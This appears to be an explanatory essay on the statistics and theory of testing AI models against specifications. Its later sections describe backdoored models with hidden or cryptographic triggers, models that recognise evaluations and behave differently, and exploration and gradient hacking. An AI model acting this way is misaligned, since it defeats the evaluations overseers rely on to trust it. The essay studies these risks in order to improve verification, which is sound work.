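# How many tests it takes to verify complex model behaviour, and what assumptions about the underlying process change

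## What it means to test a model against a specification

A specification for an AI model describes how the model should behave. To test the model against it, testers give the model inputs and judge whether its outputs are acceptable. They can check only a finite number of outputs, and most specifications cover far more situations than that. The number of tests needed depends on what the specification requires and on what the testers can justifiably assume about the process that produces the behaviour.

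Most current work is on language models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a language model as a neural network trained to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers then train chat systems further to follow instructions.

### Models, specifications and checkers

For the purposes of testing, a model is a function. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, write it as L: X → Y, where X is the set of possible prompts and Y is the set of possible responses. The function may be random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, also includes the conversation so far, so the function maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the model's next action. An input is therefore the prompt together with everything before it.

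A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, or how the outputs should be distributed. It can be a formula or a sentence in ordinary language. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), natural language can express almost any requirement but leaves room for dispute, while formal specifications are precise but hard to write for open-ended tasks. As a compromise, the paper suggests stating the goal in words and adding a formal safety constraint, such as a ban on deleting files outside one directory.

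A checker applies the specification to a single response. The simplest checker returns only pass or fail, while the scoring function in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives each question-answer pair a number between 0 and 1. Checkers make errors, and running more tests with the same checker does not correct them. Cybenko and colleagues list reference answers of doubtful quality among the common faults of published evaluations.

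A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Internal access means access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed in deployment, or to its activations, the values the network computes for a particular input. Much of the literature calls this white-box access, but usage varies. Cybenko and colleagues also include knowledge of the training data.

Testing is adaptive when the tester chooses each test based on earlier results. For example, a tester who finds a wrong answer about leap years may well ask ten more questions about them. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the answers are no longer independent random samples, and the simplest statistical formulas require independence.

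Those formulas use two numbers, accuracy and confidence. Accuracy, usually written ε, is the largest error the tester will tolerate in the conclusion. Confidence, written 1 − δ, is the probability that the whole procedure, repeated with fresh samples, gives a conclusion within that error. For example, *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, draws N prompts independently from a stated distribution, counts the k acceptable responses, and uses N and k to compute an interval that contains the true rate of acceptable responses with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The sample complexity of a question is the smallest number of tests that supports an answer with a given accuracy and confidence.

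### Why nobody can test every input

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of 100 tokens. A tester who ran a billion prompts a second for the age of the universe would run about 4 × 10^26. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^200 made sense, 10^270 would remain.

The problem is older than language models and appears in much smaller devices. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform.

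### Four things that "the model meets the specification" can mean

A shop that uses a language model to answer its customers could mean any of four things when it says the model meets its specification.

Meeting a specification might mean that the assistant usually complies in a fixed set of situations, for example that it states the refund policy correctly in at least 95% of conversations like last month's. In symbols, if D is the distribution of those conversations, the probability of an acceptable response to an input from D is at least 1 − ε, where ε is 0.05 in this example. The claim applies only to D. A tester who can sample from D can estimate the probability, and the number of samples needed depends on how rare the failures of interest are.

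The shop might instead mean that the assistant complies on every input, for instance that it never reveals one customer's address to another. This is a worst-case claim, so a single exception makes it false. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that adding one hostile task to the set may barely move an average over many tasks, but the worst-case score drops to the score on the new task. Random sampling is poorly suited to testing a worst-case claim because, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham observe, no finite number of samples can distinguish a system that never gives a ridiculous answer from one that does so with some tiny probability.

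The gap matters most when failures are not scattered at random. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute notes that in standard learning theory, the permitted failures are distributed over inputs according to the data distribution, whereas a sufficiently advanced system might control where its failures fall. An error rate of one in a million gives less assurance if the failing case is the one an attacker, or the system itself, would pick.

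Some specifications concern the outputs taken together. Suppose the shop asks the assistant to draw a prize winner from ten entrants, each with an equal chance. Any single winner is acceptable, so a checker that looks at one response at a time can't detect a problem, even if the same entrant wins half the draws. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formalizes this problem for strings of text. Let P be the unknown distribution of the model's outputs and Q the required one. The distance between them is the sum of |P(s) − Q(s)| over all strings s. The tester should reject when the distance exceeds ε and accept when it is well below ε (the underlying procedure uses a threshold of ε/3), and it should be right with probability at least 1 − δ. Statisticians call this identity testing.

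Finally, the shop might mean that the assistant will comply in situations unlike those tested. The shop tested the assistant on questions from customers at home and now plans to open in another country, where the goods, the law and the customers' habits differ. The claim can be as modest as the first one, say 95% correct answers, but the tester has no samples from the distribution it covers. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda lists both such a shift in inputs and a determined adversary's prompt among the ways a model that did well in training can later act unsafely.

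Santos-Grueiro explains why test results do not settle this last claim. A test protocol exposes only a finite set of histories. Two hypotheses about the model are equivalent under the protocol if they give the same probability to every set of results it could produce. No analysis of the results can then tell them apart, however differently the model would behave elsewhere under each hypothesis. His theorem concerns models whose behaviour may depend on some signal correlated with being under test. Passing shows only that such a model belongs to the class of models that comply under test conditions. The dependence need not involve deception, since a model can also be overfitted to the phrasing of test questions. The theorem shows that input–output results alone cannot rule out this dependence, but not that any particular model has it. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need other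 information, such as internal signals.

### Three senses of "process"

That other information concerns how the behaviour comes about, and people mean at least three things by this. One is the computation by which the model's weights turn an input into an output. Another is the set of abilities or concepts the model draws on, such as knowing how to carry a digit in arithmetic. The third is the training that produced the model, including the data, the objective and the order of events.

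*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) makes a similar division, comparing the study of training dynamics to physics, of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and of capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Each kind of claim needs different evidence. Claims about computation need internal access, and claims about training need records of what the developer did. Claims about abilities often rest on patterns across many answers, which a tester can collect without internal access.

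A process assumption is a claim of any of these kinds that limits what could have produced the behaviour. The input–output functions that the model might still be, given that assumption, form the hypothesis class. Even a limit on the model's size counts. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Scott Aaronson, 2011) discusses an old thought experiment in which a machine holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table. A finite table could pass any test of bounded length, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of entries at 10^400 for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The claim that a real computer cannot be such a table is therefore a process assumption, though a very safe one.

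Stronger assumptions about a system rule out more possible behaviours, but they are also more likely to be wrong. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) deals with software whose code the tester cannot see. It notes that a tester can be sure that a learned model of the software is correct only under strong assumptions, such as a maximum number of internal states, and that these assumptions are typically unrealistic.

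Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that, in judging whether a machine understands a subject, looking inside it adds nothing useful to observing how well it answers questions. That is a defensible view of what "understanding" means. The practical problem remains, because most of the machine's possible answers are never collected, and facts about the process that produces them may be evidence of what they would be.

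### Worden's multiplier

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) gives a simple example of how the underlying process affects what tests can show. A program multiplies integers by looking up each product in a very large table of stored facts, and nobody knows where the facts came from. A tester tries 120 multiplications and gets the right answer every time. Worden concludes that the tester has learned that the program works for those 120 cases, and that it might fail on any other. People trust a pocket calculator after similarly few trials because they can use a manageable theory of how it works to prove that it multiplies any pair of integers correctly. The trials confirm that theory.

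A footnote in Worden's paper considers the Bayesian reply that each success should raise the probability that the table is correct. He answers that the starting probability is unknown and may be so small that no finite number of successes brings the final probability close to 1. To illustrate with figures chosen here, suppose the table covers all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, which is a million products, and compare the hypothesis that it is perfect with the hypothesis that it has exactly one wrong entry in an unknown place. A table with one error passes 120 different random tests with probability 0.99988, so 120 successes multiply the odds in favour of the perfect table by only about 1.00012.

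Now suppose the tester knows that the device performs ordinary long multiplication and that its only possible fault is a failure to carry, which would make half of all products wrong. A faulty device would pass 120 random tests with probability 1 in 2^120, so the same successes multiply the odds that the device is correct by more than 10^36. The tests and results are the same in both cases, and only the list of possible faults has changed.

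Worden explains the difference by comparing amounts of information. He holds that a theory deserves belief only if the data it explains contain more information than the theory does. Each product in the million-entry table takes up to 20 bits to write down, so the table holds roughly 20 million bits, while 120 results supply at most 2,400. A description of long multiplication that fitted into 1,000 bits would meet this condition.

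Worden's argument works against claims about every input, but it goes too far when applied to claims about the average. If the 120 cases were a random sample of the multiplications that users will ask for, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below about 2.5%, without any theory of the table. But the cases provide almost no evidence about whether the table is right everywhere, and they cannot establish that any particular product is correct.

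In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra describes studying a mechanism's internal structure to convince oneself that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Learning theorists would call those cases a certifying set, meaning that any member of the hypothesis class that is correct on all of them is correct everywhere. Dijkstra treated the structure as something programmers could choose, and he urged them to write programs for which this reasoning stays short.

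### Can a neural network have a theory?

Nobody writes a neural network that way, and Worden believes the approach cannot work for one. A theory of a large network, he argues, would be a catalogue of billions of connection weights, with no more structure than the table of products. The only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network on the given input, and a tiny change in that input might change the output completely. He thinks future engineers or a superintelligent AI would fare no better. Safety would then have to come from a separate, well-understood guardrail around the network.

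Worden's claim that no useful theory of deep learning can exist is contested. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory is already taking shape. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of networks, since researchers can measure every weight and activation. A system with many parts can still have a simple theory. Statistical mechanics, for example, describes a gas without tracking each particle. However, the theory Simon and colleagues foresee deals mainly in aggregate statistics and favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, and they expect that extending it to large language models will take considerable time. If they are right, Worden is wrong, but it may still be impossible to guarantee a model's behaviour on every input.

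Small networks provide more direct evidence against Dijkstra's argument. *Spec2Weights* (2026) attaches certificates to small networks written by language models, stating on which inputs and in which arithmetic each network is exact. Outside that domain the networks fail silently, so each certificate has to be kept with its network. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) sets out conditions for learning such tasks exactly and verifies a key one for multiplying two binary numbers of ℓ digits. Its construction uses 11ℓ templates, which is 297 for the 27-digit numbers Dijkstra considered, compared with 2^54 possible multiplications.

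Worden's general claim that a neural network cannot have a manageable theory is false as stated, because some small networks built for tasks with exact rules do have one. These examples leave open whether the claim holds for large language models trained on ordinary text. The answer matters greatly to the case for testing a model's process. Without an assumption about that process, no feasible number of tests can verify some of the four claims, especially those about every input and about situations unlike those tested. If testers could check such an assumption from behaviour, training records or the weights themselves, some of those claims might become testable. A mechanistic estimate, for example, uses the weights to calculate behaviour without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

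## How many tests a failure rate needs

The claim that a model usually complies on a stated distribution of inputs takes the fewest tests of the four. Suppose a tester picks n of last month's conversations at random and checks how often the shop's assistant misstates the refund policy. The failure rate in the sample will differ from the true rate by chance, but an inequality published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963 bounds the probability of a large difference. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the form that fits this case. If n independent results each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true average by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

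If we set this probability to δ and solve for n, we get n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so we need about 18,400 tests. Halving the allowed error ε quadruples this number, but raising the confidence to 99.5% (δ = 0.005) with ε still at 0.01 increases it only to about 30,000.

The formula has no term for the specification or the model, so it is the same whether the refund policy fills one sentence or a hundred pages, and whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. Once the checker has reduced each response to pass or fail, estimating the failure rate is the same statistical problem as estimating the bias of a coin.

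The number of tests grows slowly with the number of clauses in the specification, because the tester can check each response against every clause. Suppose there are 1,000 clauses and the tester wants 95% confidence that all 1,000 estimated failure rates are within one percentage point of the true rates. The probability that at least one estimate misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is enough to allow each clause a δ of 0.05/1,000. The formula then gives about 53,000 tests, and a million clauses would need about 87,500. Checking 53,000 responses against 1,000 clauses still takes 53 million judgements. The tester also has to fix the clauses in advance. Someone who searches the responses for a pattern and then tests that pattern on the same responses has in effect tested many clauses but allowed for only one in the calculation.

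### Rare failures

Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point is too coarse when the failure is serious. If the assistant gave one customer's address to another in 1% of conversations, the shop would have to shut it down. Hoeffding's formula requires more tests than necessary at the low rates that matter here, because n grows with 1/ε². Measuring a rate to within one in ten thousand would take about 184 million tests.

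A tester who sees no failures can put a much tighter bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). This bound falls to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. So n clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 clean tests. In Srivastava's example, where the failure rate is one in a thousand, the first failure appears after 1,000 tests on average, but a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

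The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n only if all n tests pass. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one near the end needs over 50% more tests to reach the same bound.

To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion inputs, a tester needs about three billion clean tests. Such a strict target can be reasonable because, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, people send language models billions of queries a day, and at that volume a one-in-a-billion failure happens daily. A developer could run three billion tests by using many copies of the model at once, which would cost $30 million at a cent per test. But the developer would have to start the count again for each new version of the model, or if users began asking different things.

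The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, where testing could not be accelerated so easily. The usual target for the most critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not measure reliability at that level. They also examined a popular remedy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a vote among them. If the versions fail independently, they will very rarely fail together, and modest testing of each would be enough. They objected that nobody could confirm this independence by experiment at such low failure rates,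 just as nobody could measure the reliability directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, use a Bayesian argument to show that an observer with no strong prior opinion, who has seen a program run for t hours without failure, can give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failure.

### Twenty yes-or-no features

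A model can have a low overall failure rate and still always fail in a particular situation. Suppose the shop describes each conversation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the customer is a minor, whether the order is late, and whether the message is in English. These features have 2^20, or about a million, combinations. The shop wants a failure rate below 1% in every combination, so that no group of customers gets a broken service.

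Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 300 clean tests. Without an assumption that connects one combination to another, the tester has to run 300 tests on each, or about 310 million in all. This gives 95% confidence in each bound separately. For 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, the correction used for the 1,000 clauses raises the number to about 1,680 tests per combination, or 1.8 billion in all.

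Testing a thousand clauses requires almost no extra tests, while testing a million combinations requires hundreds of millions. This is because every response is evidence about every clause, but a response to an adult with a late order reveals nothing about minors unless the tester assumes that the assistant treats the two alike in some respect. Random sampling doesn't solve this problem. If all combinations are equally common and the assistant fails in exactly one, its overall failure rate is about one in a million, and a sample of 18,400 conversations has a 98% chance of missing the failure. Far fewer tests are needed if failures depend on only a few features at a time, but that is a claim about how the model works.

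### Forecasting failures from near misses

A tester who records only passes and failures loses information, because some passes are much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures at volumes they have not tested.

Their method relies on the randomness of a model's responses. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for a dangerous chemical. A query that the model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. When the unwanted behaviour is producing a particular harmful sentence, the researchers can calculate this probability exactly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without sampling any responses.

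They then study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Their main assumption is that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the highest probability for larger numbers of queries.

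The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families, and one of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail of this straight-line form. Jones and colleagues support choosing the Gumbel family by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, but they don't derive it.

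Suppose, for example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore exceed 10^−4.5, one in 100,000 about 10^−3.4, and one in a million about 10^−2.5, or 1 in 340. A thousand tests could thus be used to predict a query that elicits a harmful response once in a few hundred attempts, even if none of those tests produced one.

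To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the true maximum. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum in 72% of cases across all settings, and in 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

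These forecasts are useful for planning, though a factor of 50 is a wide margin for a safety case. They also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That was true in these experiments because one model wrote all the queries from one set of instructions. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, a scale at which checking the forecasts would be impractical.

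One weakness of the method is its reliance on the probability of a hand-picked sentence. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful response to a query. For many queries that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, drew samples from the altered model, and weighted each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely to produce a particular harmful response, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but their approach requires the model's weights.

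Two of their findings show how little a single response reveals. When the researchers took only the most likely response from the model Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful queries, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful response. Wording also mattered. For one query, Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of responding harmfully, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised this to 19%.

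Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst query in an unseen set. This is weak evidence for long-range extrapolation, since they used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the other 70%, a set only about 2.3 times as large. The queries were also paraphrases of 309 originals and were split at random, so most originals probably had versions in both sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts labelled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a small model, their forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.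 They chose that example to illustrate a large error, but the extrapolation was only eightfold.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. One is noise from the small number of top scores, which at the usual settings tends to make the forecast too high. The tail may also curve, which can push the forecast in either direction. The most dangerous cause is a kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. A line fitted to that test set would not account for the rare prompts, however well it described the ordinary ones. Missing kinds of input may be why the method did better on the queries of Jones and colleagues, which one model had written following a single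 recipe, than on the varied prompts of real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster who sees only common inputs can succeed if a model's scores on those inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During extra training, they repeatedly divide a large pool of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the model's behaviour in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training against that risk directly did. The training brings the model closer to meeting the extrapolation's assumption, but presumably only for the kinds of failure that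 the training pool includes.

Access to a model's internals allows another way to estimate very low rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, and a tester can measure each step with a modest sample. The samples are artificial activations drawn from a fitted distribution, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the fit. Their experiments used very small transformers of one to four layers. The new method was less biased than an older one that tends to overestimate, but the older one did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily.

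### When deployment differs from testing

All these calculations require the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. In a single-author preprint, Srivastava works out what can happen when they don't. He considers a model with a hidden switch that makes it behave badly on certain inputs, which he calls triggers. On all other inputs, its outputs are identical to those of a safe model. One of his examples is a self-driving car that cannot handle snow, which may be rare in the test data but an everyday event for a driver in the mountains.

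His first theorem deals with a passive tester, who draws inputs at random from the test distribution and cannot choose them. The tester wants to estimate the model's average loss in deployment, where 0 means no harm and 1 means the greatest harm. Whatever method the tester uses, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(D·L/4)(1 − e)^m

- e is the probability that an input from the test distribution is a trigger.
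- m is the number of tests, so (1 − e)^m is the probability that none of them is a trigger.
- D is the probability that an input in deployment is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs.

(Srivastava writes ε for e and δ for D, letters that elsewhere stand for accuracy and confidence.)

The proof compares the switched model with a safe one. Their average losses in deployment differ by at least D·L. If no trigger turns up in testing, the two models give the same results, and the tester can only guess which one is being tested. An estimate of the average loss is off by at least D·L/2 if it falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two models' losses. For at least one of the models, this happens at least half the time. Multiplying D·L/2 by one half gives D·L/4, and (1 − e)^m is the chance that no trigger turns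 up in testing.

If a trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 and one deployment input in five, and the difference in loss is as large as possible, then e is 0.0001, D is 0.2 and L is 1. After 1,000 tests, the chance of having met no trigger is still 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The true figure is higher. An exact calculation for these two models, whose deployment losses are 0 and 0.2, gives 0.09. Someone who had run no tests could guess 0.1 and be wrong by 0.1, so the 1,000 tests reduce the error only from 0.1 to 0.09.

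More tests lower the bound. It falls to 0.0025 after 30,000 tests, for the same reason that 30,000 clean tests rule out a failure rate of one in ten thousand. The theorem describes the worst case. Srivastava notes that it does not imply ordinary trained models contain such switches, and a real switch might leave traces in the model's other outputs.

His bound for adaptive testers, who may try any input they like, is far weaker: (e·L/4)(1 − m·e). With the same numbers it comes to about 0.00002, some 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound. The difference comes from where the proof hides the triggers. An adaptive tester could search for snow, so the proof scatters the triggers at random over all inputs, which gives every new query the same probability e of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. But deployment inputs are included in this scatter, so on average a fraction e of them are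 triggers too, and D is no larger than e. The two models then differ in deployment loss by only about e·L, so a tester who can't tell them apart makes only a small error.

For triggers to be rare for an adaptive tester but common in deployment, someone in deployment must know something that the tester doesn't. Srivastava builds such a case from cryptography. The trigger is an input that contains the solution to a puzzle, and only the holder of a secret key can solve these puzzles efficiently. The deployment environment has the key and can make every input a trigger. A tester without the key, and without a way to run the puzzle's construction forwards, has a negligible chance of producing a trigger with any feasible number of queries. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. A tester with access to the model's internals might avoid the search by reading the state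 of the switch, if a reliable probe for it exists.

### Models that recognise tests

The switch could depend on whether an input looks like a test, as in the models that Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers. If the model always distinguishes tests from real use, then e is 0 and D is 1, and Srivastava's passive bound is L/4 for every value of m.

Language models can often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international expert panel, found that models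 were distinguishing tests from deployment more often and that this had made testing before release less reliable.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a safety report, gives some evidence that this model sometimes behaves differently. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

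Testers can still catch a model that recognises tests imperfectly. If it mistook even 1% of tests for real use and misbehaved in those, 300 tests would probably expose it. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, explains that testers may lose this chance, because a cautious model could treat every input as a test unless it saw convincing proof otherwise. In an example he takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has been able to factorise. The model could easily check the factors, but no tester could supply them. Srivastava's cryptographic trigger has the same structure.

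Hubinger's essay sets out what a tester must assume before trusting four kinds of evaluation. He distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would try. In the most common kind of test, the tester gives the model inputs and observes its outputs. This can serve either purpose, but the tester must assume that the model is not gaming the evaluation, and needs a reason to believe this other than the results of similar tests. Hubinger thought this assumption would probably require a model with no awareness of its own situation. Evidence that recent models can recognise tests makes that lack of awareness hard to assume.

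Training the model on the task before testing it gives some protection against deliberate underperformance, because training that rewards success should remove the habit. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so the tester must assume that there is no exploration hacking. In exploration hacking, the model avoids successful attempts altogether, which leaves the trainer with nothing to reward. Training on ready-made examples from the same distribution as the test removes the need for this assumption, because the model no longer decides which attempts the trainer sees. The tester must still assume that there is no gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it. Hubinger considered gradient hacking difficult enough that testers could rely on such evaluations until models were well beyond human ability, unless the model could edit its own weights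 or keep a record of its commitments.

Both kinds of training-based evaluation measure capability. They show that a model can do a task after training, but they help little in predicting whether it would ever attempt the task without that training. For that question, Hubinger looked to a fourth kind of evaluation, based on how well researchers understand the model's internal workings. He put three question marks in place of its key assumption because nobody yet knew how to measure that understanding reliably.

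## Why passing tests cannot establish correct behaviour on every input

A model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can still fail on an input that nobody has tried. If the specification covers every input, as the shop's rule about customers' addresses does, a single failure violates it. Whether a feasible list of tests can rule out every failure depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of input–output functions the model might implement.

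To simplify the counting, suppose each input is a string of n bits, each output is 0 or 1, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose also that the specification allows exactly one output, f(x), for each input x. With n = 40 there are 2^40 inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, which is fewer than the number of three-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Certifying sets and teaching

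A set of tests is certifying if every wrong function in the hypothesis class fails at least one of them, so that only f passes them all. To build such a set, a tester can list the wrong functions, work out the inputs on which each one differs from f, and include at least one of those inputs for each function.

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies the same sets from a teacher's point of view. The teacher shows a learner some inputs with the right outputs, chosen so that f is the only function in the class that fits them. The same examples are a certifying set for the tester. The paper defines the teaching dimension of a class as the number of examples a teacher needs for the hardest function in it. This is therefore the largest number of tests that any specification in the class could require.

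They also show that finding the shortest list of examples is equivalent to minimum cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item in a collection. Minimum cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But if the tester repeatedly picks the input that exposes the most remaining wrong functions, the resulting list is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

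### Four hypothesis classes

If a tester assumes nothing about a model that maps n bits to one bit, the model could be any such function. For any input the tester skips, some function is wrong on that input and right on all the others, so it would pass every test. The tester must therefore test all 2^n inputs to certify that the model is correct.

Suppose instead that the n bits encode the price of an order in cents, and that the model outputs 0 below some threshold price and 1 at or above it. If the shop's rule is free delivery on orders of $50 or more, two tests are enough. If the model outputs 0 for $49.99 and 1 for $50.00, its output for every other price must also be correct. A threshold at the end of the range needs only one test. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares this with learning an unknown threshold. After k random examples, a learner's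 error is about 1/k, and a learner who chooses each example can reduce it to about 1/2^k. The tester needs only two examples because the specification already gives the threshold.

A linear function over bits selects some of the n input bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. There are 2^n such functions, one for each selection. The tester can certify one with n tests, each an input with a single 1 in a different position, because each test shows whether the model uses that bit. Fewer than n tests are not enough, because each test at best halves the number of functions that still fit, and it takes n halvings to get from 2^n functions to one. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that if the exclusive-or of any two functions in a class (the function that outputs 1 where they differ) is also in the class, the number of tests needed is at most about the base-2 logarithm of the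 size of the class.

The last class contains f and every model that meets the specification on all inputs but one. There is one such model for each input, so the class has 2^n + 1 functions, a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^n) that a tester with no assumptions has to consider. Its smallest certifying set is still all 2^n inputs.

### Why single exceptions require every test

For each input x, let g_x be the model that agrees with f everywhere except at x. The proof takes four steps.

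1. Suppose a list of tests leaves out at least one input, and call that input x.
2. The model g_x differs from f only at x, so it gives the correct output on every test in the list.
3. Since g_x belongs to the hypothesis class and is wrong at x, the list passes a model that is not correct everywhere. It is not a certifying set.
4. The same is true of any list that leaves out an input, so a certifying set must contain all 2^n of them.

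Adaptive testing, in which the tester chooses each test based on earlier answers, does not help. Suppose the tester applies a rule for choosing tests to a model that computes f, and let x be an input the tester never tries. If the tester then applies the same rule to g_x, the first test is the same because there are no earlier answers. The model g_x answers it correctly, as f does, so the second test is also the same, and so on to the end. The two runs produce identical records, so the tester must give both models the same verdict.

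A tester who chooses inputs at random might find the exception by chance. If the exception is equally likely to be any of the 2^n inputs, m different tests find it with probability m/2^n. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers assumes that each input is a trigger with probability e, in which case m queries find a trigger with probability at most m·e.

For every hypothesis class, a tester examining a correct model sees only answers that the specification already predicts. These answers give no guidance on what to try next, so the tests must form a certifying set, just as if the tester had chosen them all in advance. Adaptive testing is useful for discovering how a faulty model fails. For example, a tester who finds that the model charges for delivery at $50.00 could locate the threshold it uses with about a dozen more tests, each halving the range of possible prices.

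### Easy to learn, hard to certify

Learning theorists often measure a class of functions by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible pattern of outputs on those inputs, some function in the class produces that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. It largely determines how many random examples a learner needs to predict most outputs correctly, whatever the distribution of inputs.

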